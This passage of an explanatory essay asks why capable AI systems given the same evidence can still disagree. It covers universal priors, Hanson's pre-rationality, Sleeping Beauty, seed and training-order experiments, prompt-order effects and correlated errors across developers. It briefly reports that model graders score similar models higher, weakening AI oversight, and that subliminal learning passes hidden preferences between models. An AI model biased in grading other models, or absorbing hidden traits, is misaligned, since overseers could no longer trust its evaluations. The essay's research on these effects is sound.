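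The reason comes from an argument by Hilary Putnam, which works like Nature's winning strategy in Foster and Vohra's forecasting game. For any prior that a program can calculate, another program can produce an infinite string of bits in which the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. The prior therefore gives the whole string a probability of 0, since otherwise its predictions would eventually improve.

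Another computable prior may give that string a positive probability. For example, if the first reasoner treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the string could be endless zeros, which a second reasoner might consider quite likely. By Nielsen and Stewart's law, the second reasoner must expect from the start that the two may polarize.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same strings would exclude some computable patterns before any data arrive, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth also considers a supporter who claims to hold the exact prior and to use approximations only to report it. A physical system, even a superintelligent one, probably could not do this, since it can presumably represent and act on only what it can compute.

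Neth's result removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that good approximations would disagree about ordinary data. Putnam's strings are designed to defeat a particular reasoner, unlike readings from a seepage gauge. Two approximations that search the same large set of programs may agree closely on reservoir levels. But two excellent systems could now differ in their choice of search method as well as their choice of machine.

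### Treating the origin of a prior as evidence

Even if nobody can write down the right prior, two systems might still have reason to give up the ones they have. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by considering where priors come from. If you learned that you firmly believe fleas sing only because an experimenter altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks reasoners should examine the origins of their priors in the same way.

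To do this, we imagine each reasoner at an earlier stage, before it has received its prior. Its *pre-prior*, q, covers both the state of the world and which priors everyone will be given. Hanson's condition of *pre-rationality* for reasoner i is

qᵢ(E given that the priors are p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

A pre-rational reasoner's prior is therefore the one it would have reached by updating its pre-prior on which priors everyone received. The reasoners don't need to share a pre-prior.

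Suppose a lottery decides which of two dam systems gets a prior probability of 0.5 for a crack and which gets 0.1, and system A draws 0.5. If A thinks the lottery had no bearing on whether the wall is cracked, its pre-prior must give a crack the same probability whichever number A drew. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.5 if A drew 0.5 and 0.1 if A drew 0.1, so A can't hold this view of the lottery and also be pre-rational.

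To be pre-rational, A would have to believe that the draw was connected with the wall's condition. If A thinks each result of the draw was equally likely overall, it must put its chance of drawing the higher number at 0.83 if the wall is cracked and 0.36 if it is sound. B must believe the same about its own chances. Only one of them can draw the higher number, so their beliefs about the lottery contradict each other, which is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

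Hanson applies the argument to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each would have to think that the process that formed their own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe, and that the other's prior carried no further information about it. Genes can't justify these beliefs, because even if optimism is partly inherited, whether you or your sister got an optimism gene didn't depend on whose case made optimism more appropriate.

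*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) had already set out the range of opinion on whether priors can rationally differ. Views range from holding that no difference between priors is rational to holding that a prior is like a utility function, so it makes no sense to call one more rational than another. Hanson aims his argument at the large middle ground, where people accept some differences but not others. The argument requires only that a reasoner's beliefs be consistent with its own account of how it got them.

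### The AI whose prior came from a coin toss

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai tested the argument on a simple case. A programmer tosses a coin to decide which of two priors to give an AI. One prior makes the probability of heads on a later toss 0.6, and the other makes it 0.4. The programmer tells the AI all this, and adds that the two tosses are unconnected.

Suppose the AI received 0.6. It breaks no law of probability by keeping that number. But it isn't pre-rational, because it would have received 0.4 if the first coin had landed the other way, and it knows the first coin doesn't affect the second. Hanson's paper doesn't say what the AI should do. Asking the AI what it would have believed earlier doesn't help, since it may answer that heads always had a probability of 0.6 and that a version of itself that received 0.4 would have been wrong.

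In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai (2009) suggests one solution. Because the two possible versions of the AI are symmetric, each can work out that if it moves to 0.5, the other would too. No other number has this property, so both can settle on 0.5 without communicating.

The solution depends heavily on symmetry, and the dam systems' priors of 0.5 and 0.1 have no such obvious midpoint. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.3, but taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1:1 and 1:9, gives 1:3, or a probability of 0.25. So two systems that agreed to abandon their priors could still disagree about what should replace them.

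Dai also objected that pre-rationality seems to prove too much. If an agent should treat its prior as something it was given, perhaps it should treat its utility function the same way, and then all such agents would want the same things. In the discussion that followed, Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the reasoner changes, but that values are partly about the reasoner, so they can reasonably differ.

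Nine years later, the AI researcher Abram Demski returned to the case in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018). Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with an AI that keeps 0.6, even though it breaks no rule, but doubts that pre-priors explain why. No actual agent has one, so it is unclear why an agent should care whether its prior fits one. Demski would prefer a condition on the agent's ordinary beliefs that made it correct itself when it learned how it was built. For example, we could design a robot to repair its beliefs after finding evidence that a cosmic ray had changed them.

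Hanson replied to Demski that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point, and that a new constraint is useful even without one. He restated his argument more simply in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after the paper. He argued that anyone who keeps a prior different from other people's must believe "my prior had special origins", and that the easiest way to avoid believing this is to have a common prior.

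Schoenfield's permissivism leads to nearly the opposite advice. She argues that if the evidence allows more than one belief, learning that your upbringing gave you one of them is no reason to become much less confident in it. Her reasoner judges its standards by those same standards, so it still expects to be right. Hanson asks what the reasoner would have thought before it had any standards. The two positions differ on whether a reasoner must justify its beliefs from that earlier viewpoint, which it never occupied.

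For AI systems, Hanson's argument is strongest when a difference plainly arose at random. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an AI whose programmer set its general level of optimism by hitting keys at random. The AI learns to predict the world well, but the setting still affects its views on anything it doesn't know, such as the state of a hidden part of a wall. It has no good reason to think that those keys gave it a better setting than others would have.

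The case is different when two developers chose their systems' designs carefully, because one may have tested its system much more thoroughly than the other. But test results are evidence, and once the systems share them, Hanson's argument applies to any remaining difference between their priors. The systems then have a reason to distrust that difference, though the argument doesn't determine which prior they should adopt.

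### Sleeping Beauty

Two reasoners can also disagree when they have the same evidence and the same priors. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she give to heads?

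The philosopher David Lewis defended the answer 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2, and she already knew that she would wake up at least once however the coin landed. On his view, she learns nothing new about the toss when she wakes up, so she has no reason to change that probability.

Adam Elga argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, she can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so those two situations should be equally likely. Suppose she then learns that it is Monday. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night without changing anything, and she should give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. That makes heads and Monday as likely as tails and Monday. All three situations are therefore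 equally likely, and only one of them includes heads.

Each answer has an awkward consequence. On Lewis's view, the two tails situations have a probability of 1/4 each, so if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her probability of heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. On Elga's view, her probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although she could predict the change on Sunday.

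Bayes' rule doesn't settle the matter because it explains how to update on facts about the world, while Beauty has lost track of her own place in it. Some philosophers describe the dispute as one over priors for combinations of coin result and day, but both sides gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday. They differ over how that number should carry over to a waking whose date Beauty doesn't know.

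Software could easily be in Beauty's position. An operator might toss a coin, run a system once after heads and twice after tails, and clear its memory between runs. Two superintelligent systems could understand the set-up perfectly and still disagree about the probability of heads, with one answering 1/2 and the other 1/3, if their designers had built in different rules.

Repeating the experiment wouldn't show which system is right. In a thousand trials, about 500 tosses would land heads, producing about 500 of the roughly 1,500 wakings. Both systems would predict these figures. One is calibrated if we count each toss once, and the other if we count each waking. They could even agree on every bet. If Beauty can bet on heads at each waking, she should want odds of at least 2:1, because she loses twice whenever the coin lands tails. If the researchers allow only one bet per trial, even odds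 are fair.

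## Experiments that change only the seed or the order of training data

A neural network has no explicit prior to inspect, so researchers can instead train the same network twice on the same data and change only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The seed sets the *starting weights*, which are the random values of the network's adjustable numbers before training, and the *training order*, which is the sequence of training examples. If the two networks answer a question differently, the data can't be the reason. No other kind of experiment comes closer to giving two systems the same information throughout training.

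### Why gradient training depends on order

Networks learn by *gradient descent*. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a step in the direction that reduces the error. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Take a network with a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each target it meets.

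| Targets | Start | After the first target | After the second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second target counts twice as much as the first because the second step halves the first target's effect. A Bayesian would end with the same probabilities in either order.

The effect of order also depends on the size of the steps. If the weight moved all the way to the first target and then halfway to the second, it would end at 0.5, the average of the two, in either order. Steps usually shrink during real training too. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) treats this shrinking as a kind of averaging. That would explain why, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, a chosen order beat random shuffling when the steps stayed the same size but lost much of its advantage when they shrank.

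*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) sets out how order affects networks with many weights. A batch's *gradient* gives the slope of its error for each weight. If a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient for B is approximately

gradient of B without A − step size × curvature of B × gradient of A

where the curvature measures how quickly B's gradient changes as the weights move. The last term exists only because A came first. When the order is random, these terms point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel over a long run. They can still affect the result, because many settings of a network's weights fit the same data about equally well, and early steps can decide which of them the network approaches.

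LeDoux also trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, using 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of all possible sums. A network that saw the examples in a new random order on each pass got only 0.30% of new sums right after 5,000 passes. Two networks that each saw the same examples in a fixed order, repeated on every pass, reached 99.5% within 659 passes, even though one of those orders was a random shuffle.

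The effect was far weaker when data were plentiful. With a divisor of 97 and about a quarter of all possible sums, networks learned the task with fresh shuffles too, and a fixed order sped up learning by only about 20%. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so the same order isn't repeated hundreds of times. LeDoux's test shows that order can determine what a network learns, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large language model.

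### Retraining a language model with a new seed

A language model first learns, in *pretraining*, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens.

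Accuracy was similar from run to run, except for two runs at the largest size whose error jumped during training. Individual answers varied more. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. On two multiple-choice science tests, κ settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, they would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

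Agreement was higher, at about 0.7, near step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the models still performed poorly. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models had all begun with the same wrong default answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten runs at each size more closely. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, using a measure that is 0 when two models' probabilities are identical. The runs went through four phases:

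- Until about step 16, the models treated all tokens as almost equally likely, so they differed little.
- Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is and became much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text, each in its own way, and moved sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again.

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while they diverged from each other. For example, if the right probability is 0.5 and two models both start at 0.1, they could move to 0.3 and 0.7. Each would be twice as close to the right answer, but the gap between them would have grown from 0 to 0.4.

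In the last phase, larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ones finished about as far apart as they had started. The largest size may have looked less consistent than it usually is, because its five seeds included one of the two runs that van der Wal and colleagues had marked as failures.

The models came to agree more closely on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up less alike than before training. So the runs agreed best where the data were plentiful, and a question about one old dam is more like a rare word in that respect.

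Retrained models can also agree with one another more closely than with their data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared the PolyPythias models' predictions with how often each token followed a given stretch of text. Larger models varied less from run to run. At the two largest sizes compared, the gap between runs was smaller than the average gap between the models and the data. Part of the runs' agreement therefore came from their shared design and training method rather than from learning the data correctly.

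### Equal accuracy with different answers

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They compared every pair of runs answer by answer.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Questions that two runs answered differently |
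|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.2 points | 5.2% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 20.9% |
| Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 32.4% |

On the first task, the seeds barely changed the accuracy, yet two runs still gave opposite answers to about one question in 20. On the second, two runs disagreed on about one in five. Each question has only two possible answers, so whenever two runs differed, one was right and the other wrong. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would not know that the choice of seed had decided those answers.

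However, the study's most dramatic figure must be a mistake. It reports that on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, two runs were both correct only 52% of the time, although average accuracy was about 90%. Two runs that are each right 90% of the time must both be right at least 80% of the time. Answers tended to be more consistent on tasks with larger training sets, but the correlation was only about 0.4.

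### Different methods for the same task

Two runs can also give the same answers by different methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through a long series of rearrangements and give their final order. The models consistently learned one of two methods.

The first method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so eight rearrangements take three rounds. The second uses the fact that any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects. The model first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders. It then chooses among the rest by combining neighbours as in the first method.

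To identify the methods, Li and colleagues copied parts of a model's internal activity from one input to another to see which parts affected the answer. They also trained simple classifiers to predict the odd-or-even result from that activity. Some models used the first method and others used the second, even when only the order of their training data differed.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences about as long as those they had trained on. Models that used the first method generally kept working on longer sequences at which the others failed. Two such systems could therefore agree on every ordinary test but disagree on an unusual case.

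Earlier training could also determine which method a model learned. When Li and colleagues first trained models to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even, the models then learned the shortcut method. A different preparatory task always led models trained from scratch to learn the first method. A model's design and starting weights had a large effect on which method it learned, while its size had little effect.

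### Separating starting weights from order

Van der Wal and colleagues, Fehlauer and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues used seeds that changed the starting weights and the training order together, so their studies can't show which of the two caused the differences. The same is true of the comparison between the PolyPythias models and their data.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effects of starting weights and data order separately in a model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Instead, either change alone produced almost as much variation as both together, which suggests that any small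 early difference can send training along a different path. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these figures give little reason to think that order doesn't matter when the starting weights are the same.

Whether data order or starting weights have more effect can depend on what researchers measure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training a model with 160 million weights. The broad pattern was stable, but data order may have changed it slightly more than the starting weights did.

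*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found a case where the starting weights clearly mattered more than the training order. In *subliminal learning*, a model trained on another model's output picks up a preference from it, such as a liking for dogs, even though the output doesn't mention that preference. The preference passed more strongly between models with the same starting weights but different training orders than between models with the same order but different starting weights. When the starting weights differed, sharing an order gave no clear advantage. Some effect of the starting weights must therefore last through a whole pretraining run.

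### What training order leaves behind

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in Memory* that a model can keep a trace of when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up one, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one group after another.

Next they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a name came from the first group or the last. It was right more than 90% of the time, even on names it had not seen in training. They then trained the language model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, so that nothing in the data distinguished early names from late ones. The classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

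The model could also use this information. After a little extra training, a version trained in two stages was right about 80% of the time when identifying which stage an unfamiliar name came from. Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall strength of its activity did not fully explain the result. The trace mostly reflected how recently the model had trained on the data, since retraining on an early group moved that group to the "most recent" end.

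This is a difference in what two models store, and they may still give the same answers. But it means that mixing the data later doesn't reliably erase the effects of an earlier order. A model could also learn to trust recent information more, which would often be sensible but would make its beliefs depend on an arbitrary training schedule.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested data order on a much larger scale. They cut a large text collection into fixed pieces and trained models on the same pieces in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the pieces by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. The models had between 14 million and 1 billion weights, and the full runs covered 300 billion tokens.

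The models went through the same broad phases of training whatever the order of the data, but spent different amounts of time in each. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question structure by about 9 percentage points on average, though it gave no benefit at 410 million weights. Reversing that order removed much of its advantage. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average.

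Random order also made the smaller models less stable late in training. These differences were smaller in the model with 410 million weights and remained small at 1 billion. Elgaar and Amiri point out that sorting by word frequency also moved computer code towards the start and general web text towards the end, so the results don't isolate the effect of word difficulty. They repeated runs with several seeds only at the two smallest sizes, so for the larger models it is harder to tell a modest effect of order from ordinary variation.

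Timing also affects how models learn individual facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked when each fact appeared in pretraining and whether the model could answer a question about it afterwards. Models kept learning some facts and forgetting others, and the share of newly learned facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) uses the same set of changing facts throughout, varying only their order, and reports that the way pretraining organises such facts affects how efficiently a model can update them later.

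### When the training data contradict themselves

The important case for the dam's owner is when the records conflict. Suppose one engineer wrote that the east section was sound and another wrote that it was cracked. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model on both statements, in opposite orders, and then ask each copy about the east section.

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* comes closest to this kind of experiment. Its training data support competing conventions for the right answer. Changing only the order of the data shifted a pretrained model's balance between the competing answers by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect disappeared under a score that accepted either convention, so the order changed which answer the model committed to but not what it was able to do.

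That is good evidence that order can settle a conflict, though choosing between conventions is not quite the same as choosing between claims about the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave contradictory statements in different training stages to future work. Running their experiment with contradictory facts in both orders, over several seeds and model sizes, would take little compute, and we would learn more from it about the engineers' two reports.

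Other experiments suggest that the later claim wouldn't simply replace the earlier one. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers further trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on false claims, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, that contradicted facts it probably knew. The new answers only partly overwrote the old ones, and what the model recalled could depend on how the researchers asked. They didn't test the reverse order for comparison.

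*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion weights on data that mixed correct answers with errors. The models tended to favour correct answers over errors that followed no pattern, but when the errors followed a single coherent rule, training did not filter them out in any of the study's main conditions. A consistent false account in the archives could therefore survive regardless of the order in which a model read the data.

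### Order within a prompt

Order can matter again when the owner's two trained systems read the file, because a language model reads its prompt from beginning to end.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a drug trial to explain what a Bayesian reader would do. The patients' results are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have reported and a model gives the next patient a 0.6 chance of recovering. Now suppose we ask the model to invent results for several more patients before predicting. Over many repetitions, a Bayesian's predictions would still average 0.6, because invented results are not evidence.

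Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some tests. The models usually satisfied it over short invented sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. These models are now several generations old, and the tests used simple artificial data.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted that order changes a model's predictions and measured how much this adds to its forecasting loss, in bits, the unit used above to compare universal priors. They proved that the average extra loss from reading the evidence in one order has two parts. The first is the loss that remains if we average the predictions over all acceptable orders, and the second is the additional loss from using a single order.

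Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.7, and a model answers 0.6 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.8 in the other. The two answers average to 0.7, so the first part is zero. Picking one order at random adds about 0.036 bits of expected log loss per prediction.

After 256 observations of a coin-like process, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction compared with an exact Bayesian, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011. With four possible outcomes, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022. If the correct probability were 0.7, losses of 0.011 to 0.020 bits would correspond to typical errors of about six to eight percentage points. A forecaster who makes thousands of small predictions could tolerate errors of that size, but if the owner drains the reservoir at any probability above 0.1, one such error could change whether it is drained.

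Order has larger effects when sources contradict each other. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources that supported different answers, a reliable one, such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and an unreliable one, Reddit. Llama 3.3 70B was about 16 to 19 percentage points more accurate when the reliable source came first, while GPT-4o was about 15 to 22 points more accurate when it came last. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, showed no clear difference. Extended reasoning may have helped, but one model is not enough to show that.

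Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights written summaries and series of measurements that pointed to opposite answers, only one of which was right. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came later. The order mattered most when a forecasting tool contradicted the measurements. Some models could interpret the measurements nearly perfectly without the forecast, but gave almost no correct answers when the tool's wrong forecast came after the measurements.

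*"Lost-in-the-Later"* (2025) found the opposite tendency in a different task. When given 20 sentences about a topic, half of them true and half altered, models often made better use of factual content that came first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) traced how the order of evidence skews both the internal activity and the final answers of Llama-3.1-8B, and also found the main patterns of conflict processing in GPT-OSS-20B. Models have no universal preference for early or late evidence. Two systems could therefore read the same dam file in the same order and disagree because one gives more weight to the beginning and the other to the end.

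This kind of disagreement is fairly easy to detect. The owner can give each system the file in several orders and average its answers, which Chlon and colleagues found reduces the loss. But the shuffling must preserve the meaning. Twenty undated readings from one gauge can go in any order, but the file still has to show that one inspection took place before a repair and another after it.

### What small models can show about far larger ones

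Most of these retraining experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights, because pretraining a large model even twice is very expensive. The largest current models are probably more than a thousand times the size of the largest PolyPythias model.

Several results suggest that seed and order matter less as models grow. Larger PolyPythias models returned to similar predictions faster, and the effects of a chosen order had mostly faded in models with 410 million to 1 billion weights. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* predicts that the influence of order will keep narrowing as pretraining grows, because a particular order has less effect on a model that already has a lot of structure. Findings from small models sometimes hold at much larger sizes. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that phases it identified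 in controlled experiments also appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, although that study examined the content of the data, not its order.

Other results don't show this trend. Size had little effect on which method Li and colleagues' models learned, and Carletti and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how it resolved conflicting evidence. Source order also had large effects on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so scale alone had not removed the problem by then.

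The mechanism should carry over to superintelligent systems better than the measured sizes of the effects. Any system that learns by gradient steps, however capable, can turn out differently if its examples arrive in a different order. But figures such as a κ of 0.5 are very weak evidence of how closely superintelligent systems would agree. Retrained copies of such a system would probably agree closely on subjects with plenty of data. Small models differed most on rare words and on inputs unlike their training data, so the copies would most likely disagree about thinly documented cases, such as what is inside a particular old wall.

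Reinforcement learning could make the differences larger. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts at a task, so a small early difference can change which attempts it makes and therefore what it learns next. Two runs that began with identical data would then be learning from different data. The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments used fixed datasets, so they can't show how large this effect would be.

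## Comparisons of separately built AI systems

Two training runs of one model share the same data, design and developer. Systems from different companies differ at least partly in all three, so they are closer to the two systems that read the dam file. As systems from different companies have improved, they have come to agree more, on both right and wrong answers.

### Why accurate systems must mostly agree

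Raw agreement between two models is misleading because it rises with their accuracy, even if they have nothing else in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly and whose mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time.

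A measure called *error consistency* removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. For two models with 90% accuracy, the expected share is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, then k is 0.5, so the models have half of the possible agreement above the expected share.

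Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match and ignores how confident the models were. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to replace it, based on how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose that on every four-option question, one model assigns probability 0.7 to the right answer and 0.3 to a particular wrong answer, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the same two answers. They would agree 54% of the time. Unrelated models with the same accuracies would spread the remaining probability evenly over the three wrong answers and agree 46% of the time, so CAPA is (0.54 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.15. If the second model had put its 0.4 on a different wrong answer, CAPA would be slightly negative.

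Neither measure fully accounts for how hard the questions are. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right and each independently gets 80% of the hard half right. Both score 90%, but k is 0.11 instead of 0 because their mistakes all fall in the hard half. In the tests that Goel and colleagues used, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend they found.

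### Agreement on wrong answers

We can avoid most of the problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the models matched on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% at random.

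However, random picking is a weak baseline, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the people who miss a question and the other two attract 10% each, two unconnected people who both miss it will choose the same option 66% of the time. So a figure of 60% could be partly due to how the questions were written.

The tendency of more accurate models to make the same errors is harder to dismiss. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm results, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about seven points and a shared basic design about eight.

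Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. Using two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, they sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in the same group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Suppose the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 20 questions. Two perfect models would give the same answers to those 20 and be marked wrong on all of them. The faulty questions could account for up to 7% of the errors of a model that misses 300 questions, but up to 40% for a model that misses 50. Better models would then seem to share more of their errors because more of those errors would be correct answers marked wrong.

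Faulty labels can't fully explain the shared errors, because models' errors also coincide on simple statements with almost no faulty labels, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured an average correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a set of such statements.

Researchers often use one model to mark another's open-ended answers, so shared mistakes also affect the scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

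### How much a different developer helps

Gorbett and colleagues separated two reasons why a pair of models might both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

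Gorbett and colleagues then tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five sets of claims. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The cross-family pairs included some weaker models, which partly hid the benefit. Without those models, the rate still fell by only about one percentage point with the first probe and didn't fall at all with the second.

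The probes made fewer shared errors than the models' yes-or-no answers, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the answers. So these models didn't contain independent judgments that were missing from their written answers.

Agreement between models was a much more reliable sign of accuracy on some subjects than on others. On the simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false. On three sets of questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the share of a typical pair's matching answers that were wrong ranged from 8% to 37%.

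### When all the models fail together

Correlations between pairs of models can hide what happens in a larger group. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions. The table lists which models get each question wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Second group | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |

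In both groups, each model misses two questions and each pair misses one question together, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But a majority vote gets three questions right in the first group and only one in the second. Someone who could always tell which model to trust would get three right in the first group and all four in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. A method that chooses among the models' answers can't succeed when all of them are wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%.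 The 5.2% comes from 17 problems, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and a few grading errors would noticeably change the measured rate.

When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, far more than with options. When 67 models choose among four options, at least one will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all current systems are ignorant of the same thing.

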